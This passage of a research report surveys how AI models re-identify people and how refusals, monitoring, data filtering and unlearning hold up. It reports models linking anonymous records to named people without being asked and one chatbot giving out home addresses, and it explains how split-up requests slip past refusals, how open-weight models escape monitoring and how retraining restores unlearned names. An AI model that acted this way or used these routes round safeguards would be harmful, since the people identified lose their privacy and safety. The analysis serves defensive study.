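One remedy is to edit the text. Wen and Li tested this on 143 of their invented interviews, all of which at least one model had solved. Software that masks names of people, places and organisations lowered average accuracy only from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still succeeded on 85% of the interviews. The software leaves in phrases such as a job description next to a project and a date, and those phrases contain most of the identifying information.

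Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better and reduced average accuracy to 34%. Some models detected the contradictions between details, attributed them to transcript errors, and still named the right person. False details also make an interview useless for many kinds of research, and they may lead the attacker to the wrong person.

Wen and Li trained a small model to find the risky phrases and then deleted them. This had nearly the same success (35%) and removed less than 3% of the text. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a model that masks risky passages and then rewrites them. This method kept 72% to 76% of the useful content and allowed fewer identifications than the other methods tested, except those with formal mathematical guarantees.

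An organisation that publishes interviews or rulings can use such tools. They come too late for someone with ten years of forum posts, because other people may already have copied the posts.

### What an attacker can do with the name

Once an attacker has a name, the next steps also take little effort. In the phishing study by Heiding and others, AI agents needed only public information about known targets to write emails that worked about as well as those written by human experts.

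A fraud ring can do this without unmasking anyone, since it can start from any list of names and email addresses. Re-identification would give it material that public profiles lack, because it reveals what people said when they thought nobody knew who they were. Ko and colleagues point out that once an agent attaches a name to an AOL search history, years of searches about illness, debt or a family crisis become part of that person's record. Heiding's team did not test emails based on such material, but it would presumably make a fraudulent message more convincing. A blackmailer could use it without having to write a convincing message.

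## Tests of models trained or told to refuse

Many of the models in these experiments come from companies that train them to decline requests to identify people. Refusal is convenient because a developer can add it to a finished model and adjust it after release, but it doesn't remove the ability to identify people. The model's weights still hold whatever faces, names and writing habits it learned, and it can still compare two profiles. A refusal test therefore measures how a model responds to certain requests, which may differ greatly from what it can do.

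### How developers build a refusal

Models learn to refuse mainly through training. Once a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on requests paired with the replies the developer wants. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, gives an example. The request is a photograph of a person with a question about their personality type, and the reply is a short apology that the model can't help. Testers had collected such requests while looking for weaknesses, and reviewers checked them before training. With enough pairs, a model learns to decline similar requests it has never seen. It is hard to predict which requests the model will treat as similar, so an unusual one may still get an answer.

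A developer can also use a system instruction, which is text that the model receives before the user's message, to tell the model, for example, never to name people in pictures. An instruction takes minutes to write and needs no training. However, a business that builds its own product on the model can usually write different instructions, and someone with a downloaded copy can leave out the developer's instruction.

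Filters work outside the model. OpenAI scores both typed text and text inside uploaded images for harmful content. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an output filter that cuts off generated speech if the voice isn't one OpenAI has approved.

The last mechanism is monitoring, in which the provider looks for suspicious patterns in an account's requests and then restricts or closes the account. Unlike the other mechanisms, monitoring usually takes effect after the user has received an answer.

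OpenAI does most of its effective safety work after the initial training, reasoning that filtering the training data can't deal with harms that depend on context. Identification is one example, since a pupil and a stalker can send the same photograph with the same question.

### The first detailed figures

OpenAI's 2023 tests of GPT-4 with image input are the earliest detailed case. The company asked the model to identify celebrities, politicians and less public people, using photographs of its own employees for the last group. It reported that it could steer the model to refuse more than 98% of these requests and could reduce its accuracy to 0%.

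The score of zero is a sign that the model was steered away from answering, not that it was unable to identify anyone. OpenAI describes its accuracy tests as a choice among five answers, so a model that couldn't identify anyone and guessed would be right about 20% of the time. A model has to decline to choose to score zero. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, also refused direct requests, but its guesses included the right name for about half of the public figures in Webster and Furon's experiment.

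The 98% refusal rate covers both people the model could probably identify, such as a senator, and people it probably couldn't, such as an employee with few captioned pictures online. A refusal withholds a name in the first case but only prevents a wrong guess in the second. Wrong guesses can hurt people too, but a high refusal rate on unknown faces is no evidence that the model is withholding names it could have given.

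OpenAI ran these tests itself and assessed deliberate attempts to evade the safeguards separately. The 98% is best read as the rate for people who ask plainly and give up if refused, as many casual misusers do. OpenAI called its refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect".

### Public figures and voices

In 2023 OpenAI left open whether a model should name public figures such as Alan Turing. Anthropic and Amazon have since published rules against identifying people that make no exception for the famous. In its 2025 developer documentation, Anthropic tells customers that Claude "cannot be used to identify" people in images and will refuse to do so. Amazon's *Image understanding limitations* sets the same rule for the company's Nova models and extends it to documents and videos.

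Models' behavior varies more than these rules suggest. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined to name even Barack Obama in a photograph, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Scout named him immediately. Gemini did not name a private person from his profile picture and answered that nobody notable was present. In response to text prompts, xAI's Grok gave Futurism the home addresses of private people.

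An exception for public figures is awkward to build because the model has to recognise a face before it can decide whether the person is famous enough to name. The exception therefore requires the ability that the developer wants to restrain. Somebody also has to decide who counts as a public figure. The councillor, the campaigner and the performer in pornography mentioned earlier are all public to some degree, and a wrong decision could be dangerous for any of them.

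OpenAI's rule for voices avoids part of this problem because it depends on the words, so GPT-4o doesn't have to judge how well known the speaker is. The model may name a speaker if the recording itself reveals who it is, or if the words are a famous quotation. It should attribute "four score and seven years ago" to Abraham Lincoln no matter who reads it aloud, but refuse to identify a celebrity saying an ordinary sentence.

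Further training raised GPT-4o's rate of correct refusals on this task from 83% to 98%, and its rate of correct answers to requests it should fulfil from 70% to 83%. The second rate would have fallen if OpenAI had simply made the model refuse more often. The model seems to have learned to distinguish the two kinds of request, though it still refused about one in six legitimate ones.

### Famous, obscure and invented people

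*PII-VisBench* (Shahariar, Al Nazi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open-weight models protect some people better than others. It used 200 faces, divided by online presence into four bands of 50. The high and medium bands are the two halves of a list of 100 real people, ranked by the number of web results for their names. The low band contains real people whose photographs had almost no matches in a reverse image search. The last band contains computer-generated faces that belong to no real person.

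For each face, the researchers asked 18 models for 20 personal details, from sex and eye colour to home address and passport number. They recorded how often the models refused, and how many of the remaining answers contained personal information:

| Online visibility | Requests refused | Other answers containing personal information |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60.6% | 9.10% |
| Medium | 62.4% | 8.86% |
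| Low | 69.0% | 5.34% |
| None (generated faces) | 66.4% | 6.46% |

The last column excludes refusals, so it doesn't show the share of all requests that led to a disclosure. Multiplying the two rates for each model puts that share at roughly 4.3% for the most visible people and 2.4% for the least visible real people.

The models may have invented most of what they "disclosed" about obscure real people. A generated face has no address or passport, so everything the models disclosed about the generated faces in the bottom row was invented, and the disclosure rate for obscure people was slightly lower than the rate for those faces. The fall from 9.10% for famous people to 5.34% for obscure people may therefore reflect what the models remember about famous people, rather than better protection for private people. The researchers used a model to judge whether an answer contained personal information,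 not whether the information was true.

An invented answer can still do harm. In one of the paper's examples, the open model LLaVA-1.5 gave a street address for a generated face, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro refused. If the picture had been of a real woman, a stalker who used the address would have gone to someone else's home.

The question about the person's name is the most relevant of the 20 to identification. On average, the models refused to give the name for 47% of the most visible people and 76% of the least visible. Again, much of the difference could be due to the models being unable to identify less visible people. One of the three scoring methods counted phrases such as "I am unable" as refusals, and a model may well use such phrases for a face that was not in its training data.

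Refusal rates also varied with the scoring method. For the most visible people, Qwen2.5's rate was 28%, 57% or 82%, a spread far larger than the 8-point difference between the high and low visibility bands. The percentages are therefore not well supported, but the direction of the effect is fairly well supported, because 15 of the 18 models tended to refuse more as visibility fell.

Refusal rates varied much more between models than between visibility bands. InternVL3 14B refused at least 94% of requests in every band, while LLaVA-1.5 7B refused at most 34% in any band. Meta's Llama 3.2 refused about 88% in every band. Google's much larger Gemma 3 27B refused 41% for the most visible people and 59% for the least visible real ones. A model with half a billion parameters refused more often than Gemma did, so size does not reliably predict how often a model refuses. Newer releases are not always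 stricter either. Refusal rates rose over three generations of Qwen models but fell by about ten percentage points from InternVL3 to InternVL3.5.

Four of the 18 models (Qwen2, SmolVLM2 and two versions of LLaVA-1.5) account for about nine-tenths of the disclosures in the low band. Average disclosure rates can therefore be misleading, because an attacker can choose one of those four, all of which are free to download.

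### Refusing a question and volunteering the answer

A model can refuse to state a fact when asked and then mention it in passing. *Safe-LLaVA* (Kim, Sirnam and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRISM, a test that measures both refusals and incidental mentions. It has 2,200 images and covers age, gender, race, eye colour and weight. These traits don't identify a person by themselves, but they reduce the number of people who could match.

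The researchers asked about each trait directly, first plainly and then with an added instruction not to refuse. They also asked for general descriptions of each picture and counted how many descriptions mentioned none of the five traits:

| Model | Refused plain questions | Refused when told not to | Descriptions with no trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.4% | 8.6% | 5% |
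| InternVL3 8B | 63% | 54% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 2.9% | 8.8% | 55% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Gemma 4B | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2% |

The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini come from the supplement to *Safe-LLaVA*. GPT-4o refused every direct question, yet 64% of its descriptions revealed at least one trait. A developer who published only the first two columns could present GPT-4o as perfect. By contrast, Qwen2.5-VL answered nearly every direct question but left all five traits out of more than half of its descriptions.

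InternVL3's 63% refusal rate overstates how reliably it refuses. Kim and colleagues found that the model often expressed doubt, replying that the trait was difficult to determine from the image, and it might have answered if given a clearer photograph. A model that the team had retrained on data without these traits refused 96% to 99% of the direct questions.

In a smaller test, Kim and colleagues told four of the open models to answer without revealing private traits. This made little difference. Three still refused fewer than 8% of the questions, and the fourth, Qwen2.5-VL, refused between 2% and 30%, depending on the question's wording and which model judged the answers. The instruction was a little contradictory, since it told the models both to answer the question and to keep the answer private. But the models were also small, and small models often follow instructions poorly.

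Outsiders can't fully check the results yet. *PrivMark* (2026), which reused some of the PRISM pictures in its own test, reports that only part of the image set was public at the time.

A perfect score on PRISM would probably also be undesirable. Describing someone in a holiday photograph as an elderly man rarely endangers him, and blind users in particular have asked for such descriptions. The test is more useful for showing that measuring refusals with direct questions misses what a model discloses unprompted.

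### Links that nobody requested

As with the volunteered traits in PRISM, an agent analyzing data may identify an anonymous person as a side effect of another task. Ko and colleagues built the InferLink benchmark to measure how often this happens.

Each case consists of two invented tables of ten people, one identified and one anonymous, with exactly one person appearing in both. The tables share five kinds of information, three broad and two rare enough to single someone out. Each table also has four columns of its own that are needed for the analysis. The shared information describes personal habits in a third of the cases, places and times in another third, and a mixture in the rest.

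The researchers made 60 such cases and gave each to the models with three different requests. In one case about an online shop, the first, harmless request was to find out whether customers who write reviews spend more over the years. The second openly asked whether any customer appeared in both the purchase history and the anonymous reviews. The third gave a customer's number and asked the model to find that customer among the anonymous records. The data stayed the same, so any difference in the results comes from the request.

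Ko and colleagues then repeated everything with a privacy instruction. It told the agent not to match people across the two tables, to refuse requests for a specific person, and to offer totals and averages instead. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent linked the right person, and the share in which it completed its task, without and with the instruction:

| Request | Model | Person linked | Task completed |
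|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis | o4-mini | 0.40 → 0.05 | 0.82 → 0.75 |
| | GPT-5 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.87 → 0.77 |
| | Claude 4.5 | 0.77 → 0.07 | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Find anyone in both tables | o4-mini | 0.48 → 0.07 | 0.73 → 0.63 |
| | GPT-5 | 0.85 → 0.00 | 0.85 → 0.79 |
| | Claude 4.5 | 0.92 → 0.07 | 0.98 → 0.82 |
| Find this person | o4-mini | 0.72 → 0.20 | 0.77 → 0.60 |
| | GPT-5 | 0.85 → 0.02 | 0.87 → 0.82 |
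| | Claude 4.5 | 0.98 → 0.03 | 0.99 → 0.45 |

Without the instruction, Claude 4.5 identified the anonymous person in 46 of the 60 harmless cases, although nobody had asked it to. GPT-5 did so in eight, even though it was able to make 85% of the links when asked. An analyst who uses a model like Claude 4.5 could end up with a name in a report that was supposed to be anonymous.

No model refused a harmless request, but the models also refused very few requests that openly asked them to re-identify someone. The highest refusal rate was 25%, for GPT-5 when the request specified a particular person and the tables recorded places and times. Ko and colleagues suspect that the model treated this combination as tracking, but treated matching someone by shopping habits as routine analysis. Claude 4.5 refused at most 10% of any type of request. The o4-mini model made fewer links than the others mainly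 because it picked the wrong person, so safeguards explain little of its lower figures.

The privacy instruction nearly eliminated the links. Its effect on the rest of the task depended on the model and the request. When the request was to find a particular person, Claude 4.5 completed the rest of the task in 45% of cases, down from 99%, while GPT-5 fell only from 87% to 82%. GPT-5 apparently skipped the forbidden step and finished the rest, while Claude often abandoned the whole task.

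The 54-point loss applies to requests that many people would want a model to refuse anyway, so the harmless requests are a fairer measure of what an honest analyst would lose. On those requests, the instruction cut Claude's links from 77% to 7% and lowered task completion by five points. The tradeoff was worse for GPT-5, whose task completion fell by ten points even though it had made links in only 13% of cases without the instruction.

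These results probably overstate how well the instruction would work in general use. Ko and colleagues wrote it for this exact situation, with one identified file and one anonymous one, but a general chatbot faces many others. The tables were also tiny and contained no near-duplicates. The instruction protects people far better from a careless analyst than from a malicious one, who can often run a model without it.

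### The argument from harmless steps

The doubt that Lermen and colleagues expressed about blocking re-identification rests on an argument that goes roughly as follows.

1. Re-identification breaks down into ordinary tasks, such as summarising someone's posts, searching for similar profiles and comparing two descriptions.
2. Each task has so many legitimate uses that a model can't refuse it without becoming useless for other work.
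3. A refusal responds to the request in front of the model.
4. So someone who asks for one task at a time will never meet a refusal.

InferLink supports this argument. The three models refused none of the harmless requests, and two of them still made many links. More generally, people have repeatedly got past models' refusals by rewording requests or splitting them into parts.

The third step is the weakest. A model responds to everything in its input, including the data. When given the privacy instruction, Claude 4.5 stopped making most of the links even though the requests were still harmless, presumably because it detected that one table was anonymous and the other was not. So a model can recognise re-identification in a task that doesn't mention it. Without the instruction, the models had also fulfilled most of the requests that openly asked for re-identification. Much of the failure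 in InferLink therefore came from what developers had trained the models to refuse, and developers could change that.

The argument still holds for people who divide the work so that the model never receives both halves. It also holds for an agent searching the web, because many legitimate searches start with a few facts about a person and end with a name. Training can deter casual misusers, but it is unlikely to stop a fraud ring that can write its own software.

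### Watching the account

The usual reply is that a provider can judge an account's requests together. A single request to summarise a stranger's posts is little evidence of misuse. An attempt to identify people is much easier to recognise when one account submits a thousand sets of posts, extracts the home town and employer from each, and compares them with a list of named profiles. Splitting the job into harmless steps therefore doesn't hide it from a provider that monitors the whole sequence.

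Monitoring and enforcement could plausibly catch attempts at re-identification, but there is very little public evidence that they do. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its classifiers feed a system for monitoring and enforcement after the event, and it listed both among its safeguards again in 2024. It did not report how many re-identification attempts the system catches, how quickly it catches them, or how many innocent users it flags.

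The last of these could be the biggest obstacle, for the same reason that low base rates make a face search unreliable. Suppose one account in 10,000 is re-identifying people, and the monitor catches nine in ten of them while wrongly flagging one honest account in a hundred. Among a million accounts, it would flag 90 guilty ones and about 10,000 innocent ones. Someone would then have to read all those people's conversations, which is itself an invasion of privacy. A provider could require stronger evidence before flagging an account, but it would then miss the accounts with the least activity.

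Those accounts belong to people looking for one person. A fraud ring produces a high volume of activity, which monitoring detects best. A man trying to find his former partner may need only one conversation, and it may look like someone trying to get back in touch with an old friend. Closing his account the next day would be too late, because he would already have the answer.

A provider could test the reply directly by running a known re-identification method from ordinary-looking accounts, mixed in with real traffic. It could then publish how many of those accounts its monitors found and how many names each account had obtained by then. It could also vary the number of targets from one to a thousand to find out how many trigger detection. The outside evaluators who now work inside some AI companies would be well placed to run such a test.

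Even a very good result would apply only to models people use through an account, because no provider monitors a downloaded open-weight model. Open-weight models were among the most successful in Wen and Li's tests.

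## Tests of removing the ability from training data and weights

A model that refuses to identify people still has knowledge of them in its weights. A developer can instead keep the link between names and faces out of the training data, or remove it after training by unlearning.

### Breaking the link before training

A developer can break the link between a woman's face and her name in the training data by blurring her face or deleting her name from the captions. It can also remove the picture and caption, but then the model can't learn anything else from them, such as what a lectern looks like.

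All of these depend on software that finds faces or names in billions of items, and it will miss some. If it misses 1% of names, a student with two captioned pictures will probably have none left in the data, while a politician with 5,000 will have about 50. Filtering should therefore protect private people better than public ones.

The DataComp team used software to blur a box around each face in their public collection of captioned images, then trained models on the result. Webster and Furon audited some of these models with their name-extraction method, using several hundred photographs of each person. At 95% precision, they could still name 29.8% of people with the DataComp version of ViT-H-14 and 24.9% with the smaller ViT-L-14. With the models trained on the unblurred LAION-2B, they had named between 38.6% and 47.4%.

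At 99.5% precision, blurring faces in the training data showed no sign of reducing the model's ability to name people. The ViT-H-14 trained on blurred faces named 16.5% of people, compared with 0.7% for the ViT-H-14 trained on clear faces.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of blurring, because DataComp and LAION-2B contain different pictures. Webster and Furon also counted people as known to a model if their names appeared often enough in LAION-2B captions, and some of those people may be rare in DataComp. Training two models on the same pictures, with the faces blurred for only one of them, would be a much better test. The audit does show that a model can still name a quarter of a group of public figures after its developer blurs the faces in its training data.

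### What the blurred models recognised

To find out which clues the models used, Webster and Furon altered the test photographs. The originals show the head and a small area around it. One altered set showed only the face, and the other kept the whole picture but heavily blurred the face. These are the shares of people named at 95% precision:

| Model | Faces in its training data | Original photos | Face only | Face heavily blurred |
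|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G-14 | Clear | 44.78% | 25.91% | 0.03% |
| ViT-L-14 | Blurred | 36.25% | 2.11% | 0.25% |
| ViT-B-16 | Blurred | 6.14% | 6.14% | 0.51% |

The 36.25% for ViT-L-14 comes from this comparison of altered photographs, while the 24.9% above comes from the paper's main comparison of models. The two comparisons may have used different pictures, so I would trust the differences within the table more than any single figure.

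ViT-L-14's rate fell from 36.25% to 2.11% when the pictures were cropped to the face, which removes most of the hair, the collar and the background. The rate was only 0.25% when hair, clothing and setting were visible but the face was not. The model therefore seems to have needed the face together with these other cues. It may have learned a vague impression of each face from the blurred pictures, which became useful only when a familiar hairstyle or a team shirt narrowed the choice.

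Part of the drop must come from the cropping, since the model trained on clear faces also did worse on cropped pictures. But that model kept more than half of its success rate, while ViT-L-14 kept about 6%. The third model doesn't fit this explanation, because its rate was the same to two decimal places with and without cropping, which could be a coincidence or an error in the table.

Webster and Furon conclude that DataComp's blurring was probably too weak, but faces that the detector missed could have had the same effect. Their audit may also understate how much the rest of a picture reveals, because the test pictures show little beyond the head. An ordinary snapshot might include a tattoo, a shop front or a regular companion.

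A developer could blur more heavily, but a model trained on pictures full of grey boxes may learn less about people in general. *Unsafe2Safe* (Dinh and Jin, 2026) instead uses image-editing software to rewrite the private parts of each picture. On three standard image collections, this greatly reduced the similarity between the original and edited faces, and models trained on the edited pictures were about as accurate as models trained on the originals. Low face similarity is a good sign, but DataComp's example suggests also testing whether a trained model can name people.

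### Cleaning the text instead of the pictures

Kim and colleagues took the opposite approach to build Safe-LLaVA, the retrained model mentioned earlier for its high refusal rates. They edited the text of the LLaVA training data, which many open models use, and left the images unchanged. They aimed to remove information about the five traits that PRISM covers, such as age and race, so their results show how well cleaning the data works for traits, not for names.

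The original data contained more than 400,000 references to gender and about 54,000 to age. GPT-4o processed all of it. If a question asked for one of the traits, GPT-4o replaced the answer with a standard refusal. If only the answer mentioned a trait, GPT-4o rewrote the answer in neutral terms, so that "a young Asian man is reading" became "a person is reading". It left everything else unchanged.

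Kim and colleagues checked 500 random examples by hand. GPT-4o had correctly cleaned 132 (90.4%) of the 146 that contained a trait and had needlessly flagged 28 of the other 354. At the same 9.6% failure rate, tens of thousands of mentions would remain in the full data.

A model can learn to leave something out even when the cleaning misses a tenth of the examples. Kim and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the original and the cleaned data and asked both versions to describe pictures. With the cleaned data, the share of descriptions that mentioned none of the five traits rose from 6% to 92% when GPT judged the answers, and from 19% to 92% when Gemini did.

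The cost to general performance looks small. Kim and colleagues compared the two versions on standard tests after removing the items about people:

| Test | Original data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| POPE (which objects are in the picture) | 86.6 | 86.1 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 53.5 | 52.8 |
| SEED-Bench (general) | 55.1 | 56.4 |
| MMStar (general) | 30.7 | 33.7 |

Differences this small, in both directions, may be chance variation between training runs. The comparison also excludes items about people, where I would expect a loss. The main paper reports no drop on the full tests either, but few questions in those tests have someone's age or sex as the right answer.

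Safe-LLaVA may still be able to see the traits. Like other LLaVA models, it starts from an image encoder and a language model that other developers had already trained on uncleaned data. The cleaned data also contain explicit refusals, so the model learned in large part to refuse. A little further training might well undo this, and PRISM, the benchmark that produced these scores, doesn't test whether it would.

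### Unlearning invented people

Filtering has to happen before training, so it doesn't help someone who later finds out that a model can identify her. Retraining a large model for every such person would be far too expensive. Unlearning methods instead adjust the finished model.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely, and gradient ascent adjusts them to make the answers about the chosen people less likely. Left unchecked, this also damages everything else the model knows. Gradient difference therefore combines it with ordinary training on the people the model should remember, by minimising

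*L* = −*L*(forget) + *L*(retain),

where *L*(forget) and *L*(retain) measure the model's errors on the two groups. A third method, KL minimisation, replaces the second term with a penalty for any change in the model's predictions about the retained people. Preference optimisation doesn't reverse anything. It trains the model to answer "I cannot answer that" about the people it should forget.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, compared these four on FIUBench, a benchmark of 400 computer-generated faces. Each face has an invented name, address, health record and criminal history. The researchers first taught a model all 400 people and then tried to make it forget 20 of them. Because the people are invented, the researchers could also train a reference model that had never encountered the 20, which is what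 perfect unlearning would produce. These are the results for a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Method | Retained ability (higher is better) | Private details still given | Memory score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught the 20 people | 88.6 | 13.3% | 12.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 42.5 | 14.0% | 13.0 |
| Gradient difference | 61.6 | 18.9% | 12.6 |
| KL minimisation | 78.2 | 41.2% | 42.1 |
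| Preference optimisation | 64.5 | 6.9% | 64.2 |

Retained ability is the average of several measures of how well the model still answers other questions. The memory score estimates whether the model still holds the private answers, based on the probabilities it assigns to words.

Gradient ascent removed almost all of the model's information about the 20 people, but it also halved the model's other abilities. On a larger model with 11 billion parameters, the score for retained ability fell to 11.7. KL minimisation did much less damage to other abilities but left much of the private information in place.

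Preference optimisation gave the fewest private details in its answers, at 6.9%. This is a sign of refusal, because even a model that never knew the people scored 13.3% by sometimes guessing a detail correctly. The high memory score confirms that the information was still there. Ma and colleagues conclude that this method doesn't truly remove knowledge.

Removing just one person may be hard, since forgetting four people proved harder than forgetting 20. Forgetting 40 with the reversed-training methods reduced retained ability to a score of around 20. The methods also need the original training examples, which a company might not have kept even if it still had a customer's record. When the researchers used only written descriptions of each person's data, the model retained more ability (73.5) but also much of the private information, with a memory score of 50.1.

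Ma and colleagues acknowledge an important weakness in the benchmark, which is that the models learned about the invented people in a short round of fine-tuning just before the unlearning. A real person's details enter during the main training, mixed with the rest of the data, and may be harder or easier to remove.

### Forgetting the facts but not the person

FIUBench tests what a model knows about a face. Someone trying to identify a stranger usually has a clue and wants the name, and a model may forget the link between a clue and a person in only one direction. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) test both directions with IDUnlearn-Bench, which expands profiles from their earlier MultiPriv benchmark into 60 invented people with 24 images each. They trained six models on these people, applied seven unlearning methods, and then asked questions that were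 not in the training data. Some questions gave a name or face and asked for a fact, while others gave a fact, a document or a picture and asked who the person was.

The table shows the share of questions that Qwen3-VL 8B answered correctly when the researchers tried to remove five of the 60 people:

| Method | Removed people: facts | Removed people: name from a clue | Other people: facts | Other people: name from a clue |
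|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning anyone | 8% | 14% | 8% | 16% |
| After learning all 60 | 99% | 70% | 100% | 73% |
| Gradient ascent | 92% | 69% | 99% | 72% |
| Gradient difference | 78% | 60% | 82% | 67% |
| MMUnlearner (vision part only) | 20% | 15% | 63% | 55% |
| R2MU | 9% | 14% | 8% | 17% |

R2MU erased nearly everything the model had learned about all 60 people, although its results in the first two columns look perfect. The vision version of MMUnlearner, which changes only selected weights in the image-processing part of the model, came closest to what a developer would want. It removed almost all of the ability to name the five people, but it also removed more than a third of the facts about the other 55. On the 4-billion-parameter version of the same model, it left the name recoverable from 55% of the clues, so its success doesn't carry over reliably.

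Gradient difference removed about a fifth of the facts, but the share of clues from which the model could name the people targeted for removal fell only from 70% to 60%. Partial success at removing facts can therefore give a misleading impression of how well the method prevents identification.

Sun and colleagues also report that reducing one kind of leak can increase another, which I find less convincing. Their largest increases are on questions about whether two items belong to the same person, and the correct answer is always yes. A model damaged by unlearning may simply answer yes more often. On the smallest model, the methods that raised this score for the removed people also raised it for everyone else, which fits that explanation. Other increases are small, such as a rise from 71% to 76% on one test of combining clues, which is two more correct answers out of 45.

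### How much further training the removal withstands

A company that uses unlearning to satisfy a request can check its own model afterwards. It can't control what happens to an open-weight model after release, so the removal has to withstand further training by other people.

Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, tested unlearning on real faces. They chose ten celebrities whom a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model could already name and applied unlearning methods to three of them. They then tried to bring the names back by giving the model hints about the person, or by retraining it on some of the original pictures or on different but related ones. Many of the unlearning methods failed. The researchers take a name's return after only a little retraining as a sign that the method had suppressed the knowledge without removing it,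 and they conclude that this is often true of current unlearning.

*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) reports a similar result for a dedicated face recognition model. After one of the strongest existing unlearning methods was used to make the model forget an identity, a small amount of further training restored it, and the model again focused on the eyes, nose and mouth. The paper's own method, Spotter, limited the recovery.

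These experiments measure how thoroughly a method has removed a person from a model, which isn't quite the same as measuring the danger. An attacker trying to identify a stranger doesn't know her name, so he can't retrain a model on photographs labelled with it. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the labels from the original model, but an attacker who had that model could use it to identify her. Retraining on people he can name, or on unrelated material, helps him only if it restores the model's ability to identify people he can't name.

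*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared data filtering with circuit breaking for biology that could be relevant to weapons. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a chosen topic. After further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the circuit-broken model quickly recovered its knowledge of the topic, although the articles weren't about it. An attacker in this case needs none of the missing facts. If names behave the same way, someone who adapts an open-weight model for an innocent purpose could restore them by accident.

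O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the relevant documents. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, and they resisted relearning the removed topic through up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about it. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, and a token is a word or part of one.) Earlier safeguards had typically withstood a few dozen to a few hundred steps.

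O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that even 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms. Each of their attempts took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run many thousands. They expect finding good training data to be the larger obstacle, since the biology collection they used and its companion sets cost more than $200,000 to make.

They also suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that come from a few documents, and less well on general tendencies such as rudeness. The link between a private person's face and her name is a very precise fact, so if they are right, filtering should be a good way to keep a model from learning it, and should last longer than unlearning. This is still an argument by analogy, because they tested text models on multiple-choice questions about biology.

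### Teaching a model a new face

The obstacle that protects the filtered biology models is much smaller for faces. For *DP^2-VL*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected about 25 pictures per person, held some back for testing, and fine-tuned an open model on the rest plus some synthetic pictures. Shown new pictures, the model correctly identified the person in 94% to 95% of cases. It also learned who people's partners, relatives and colleagues were, and who owned which car or pet.

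The training required the names, so the result doesn't mean that an attacker can identify a stranger this way. Miao and colleagues are concerned that someone with a grudge could teach a model his target's name and relationships and put the model online, where anybody who photographed her could ask who she was. The model would in effect contain a small gallery of known faces. The experiment covers only ten people in each of seven situations, so it doesn't show how many faces a model could learn before it began to confuse them.

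The paper's main purpose is to prevent such training. Its method changes each picture in ways that are too small to notice but mislead a model trained on it. When every training picture was protected, the success rate fell to 2–7%. When a fifth of the pictures were unprotected, it rose again to 51–66%. Blurring the protected pictures also weakened the defence, and the stronger of two blurs raised the success rate to 32–39%.

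A person would therefore need nearly all of her pictures to be protected before they go online, including those that friends and employers post. The protection also has to be generated separately for each type of model, and she can't know which type an attacker will choose. This method may suit an organisation that publishes a whole set of portraits at once, but it can't protect pictures that are already online.

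### Why filtering protects less here than in biology

Filtering, however thorough, also doesn't stop a model from using facts supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions together with a passage that contained the answer, the models did well. Circuit breaking resisted this test better because it interferes with any use of the topic, but no combination of defences resisted an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

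In biology, an attacker may not be able to supply the passage, because the dangerous details can be scattered through specialist literature and a novice may not recognise them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search finds the information easily, a model would add little, because the attacker could read the information without it.

To identify someone, the missing fact is usually the name that goes with a photograph. A face search engine supplies it for about the price of a meal, and the user needs no expertise to understand the answer. The model then only has to read the results, as it did for the I-XRAY glasses, and no filter on personal data would remove that skill. Circuit breaking could in principle interfere with the skill, but it would also harm the legitimate work that depends on reading such text.

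A filter is also harder to specify for people than for a scientific topic. A list of suspicious terms works fairly well for pathogens, because most documents never mention them. Names appear in news reports, meeting minutes, reviews and family histories, and many belong to several people. A filter strict enough to remove every private person would also remove much of what a model learns about ordinary life. It would be out of date immediately, since people who were not online when training ended can be added to a gallery the next day.

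Filtering would most help people who have good reason to avoid being found and enough captioned pictures for a model to remember them, such as some campaigners. It would stop even a downloaded model from naming them from memory. Filtering bylines and usernames might similarly make models worse at recognizing writers from a single text. It might also make web-searching agents somewhat less successful, since Wen and Li found that these agents rely partly on memory.

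An experiment could measure this protection by training two models on the same captioned pictures, with the names of a few thousand people removed from one model's captions. Researchers could then retrain both models on half of those people and test them on the other half, with and without a gallery of named photos. The tests without a gallery would show whether retraining also restores names that the attacker never supplied. The tests with one would show how much the filtering still protects against someone who can pay for a face search.

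## What happened when companies and laws restricted face recognition

A face search engine can undo most of what filtering achieves, so the protection filtering gives depends heavily on who builds such engines and who may use them. Several of the largest technology companies could have offered one to the public but decided against it, and some governments have since outlawed the way existing engines collect their pictures. These decisions are the nearest thing to an experiment on whether withholding face search works in practice, but there is no control group, so nobody can find out how many people stalkers would have traced if Google had released a face search engine in 2011. Comparing before with after doesn't settle much either, because face recognition became far more accurate regardless of what any one company did.

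### Five companies that held back

| Company | Date | What it stopped or refused | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
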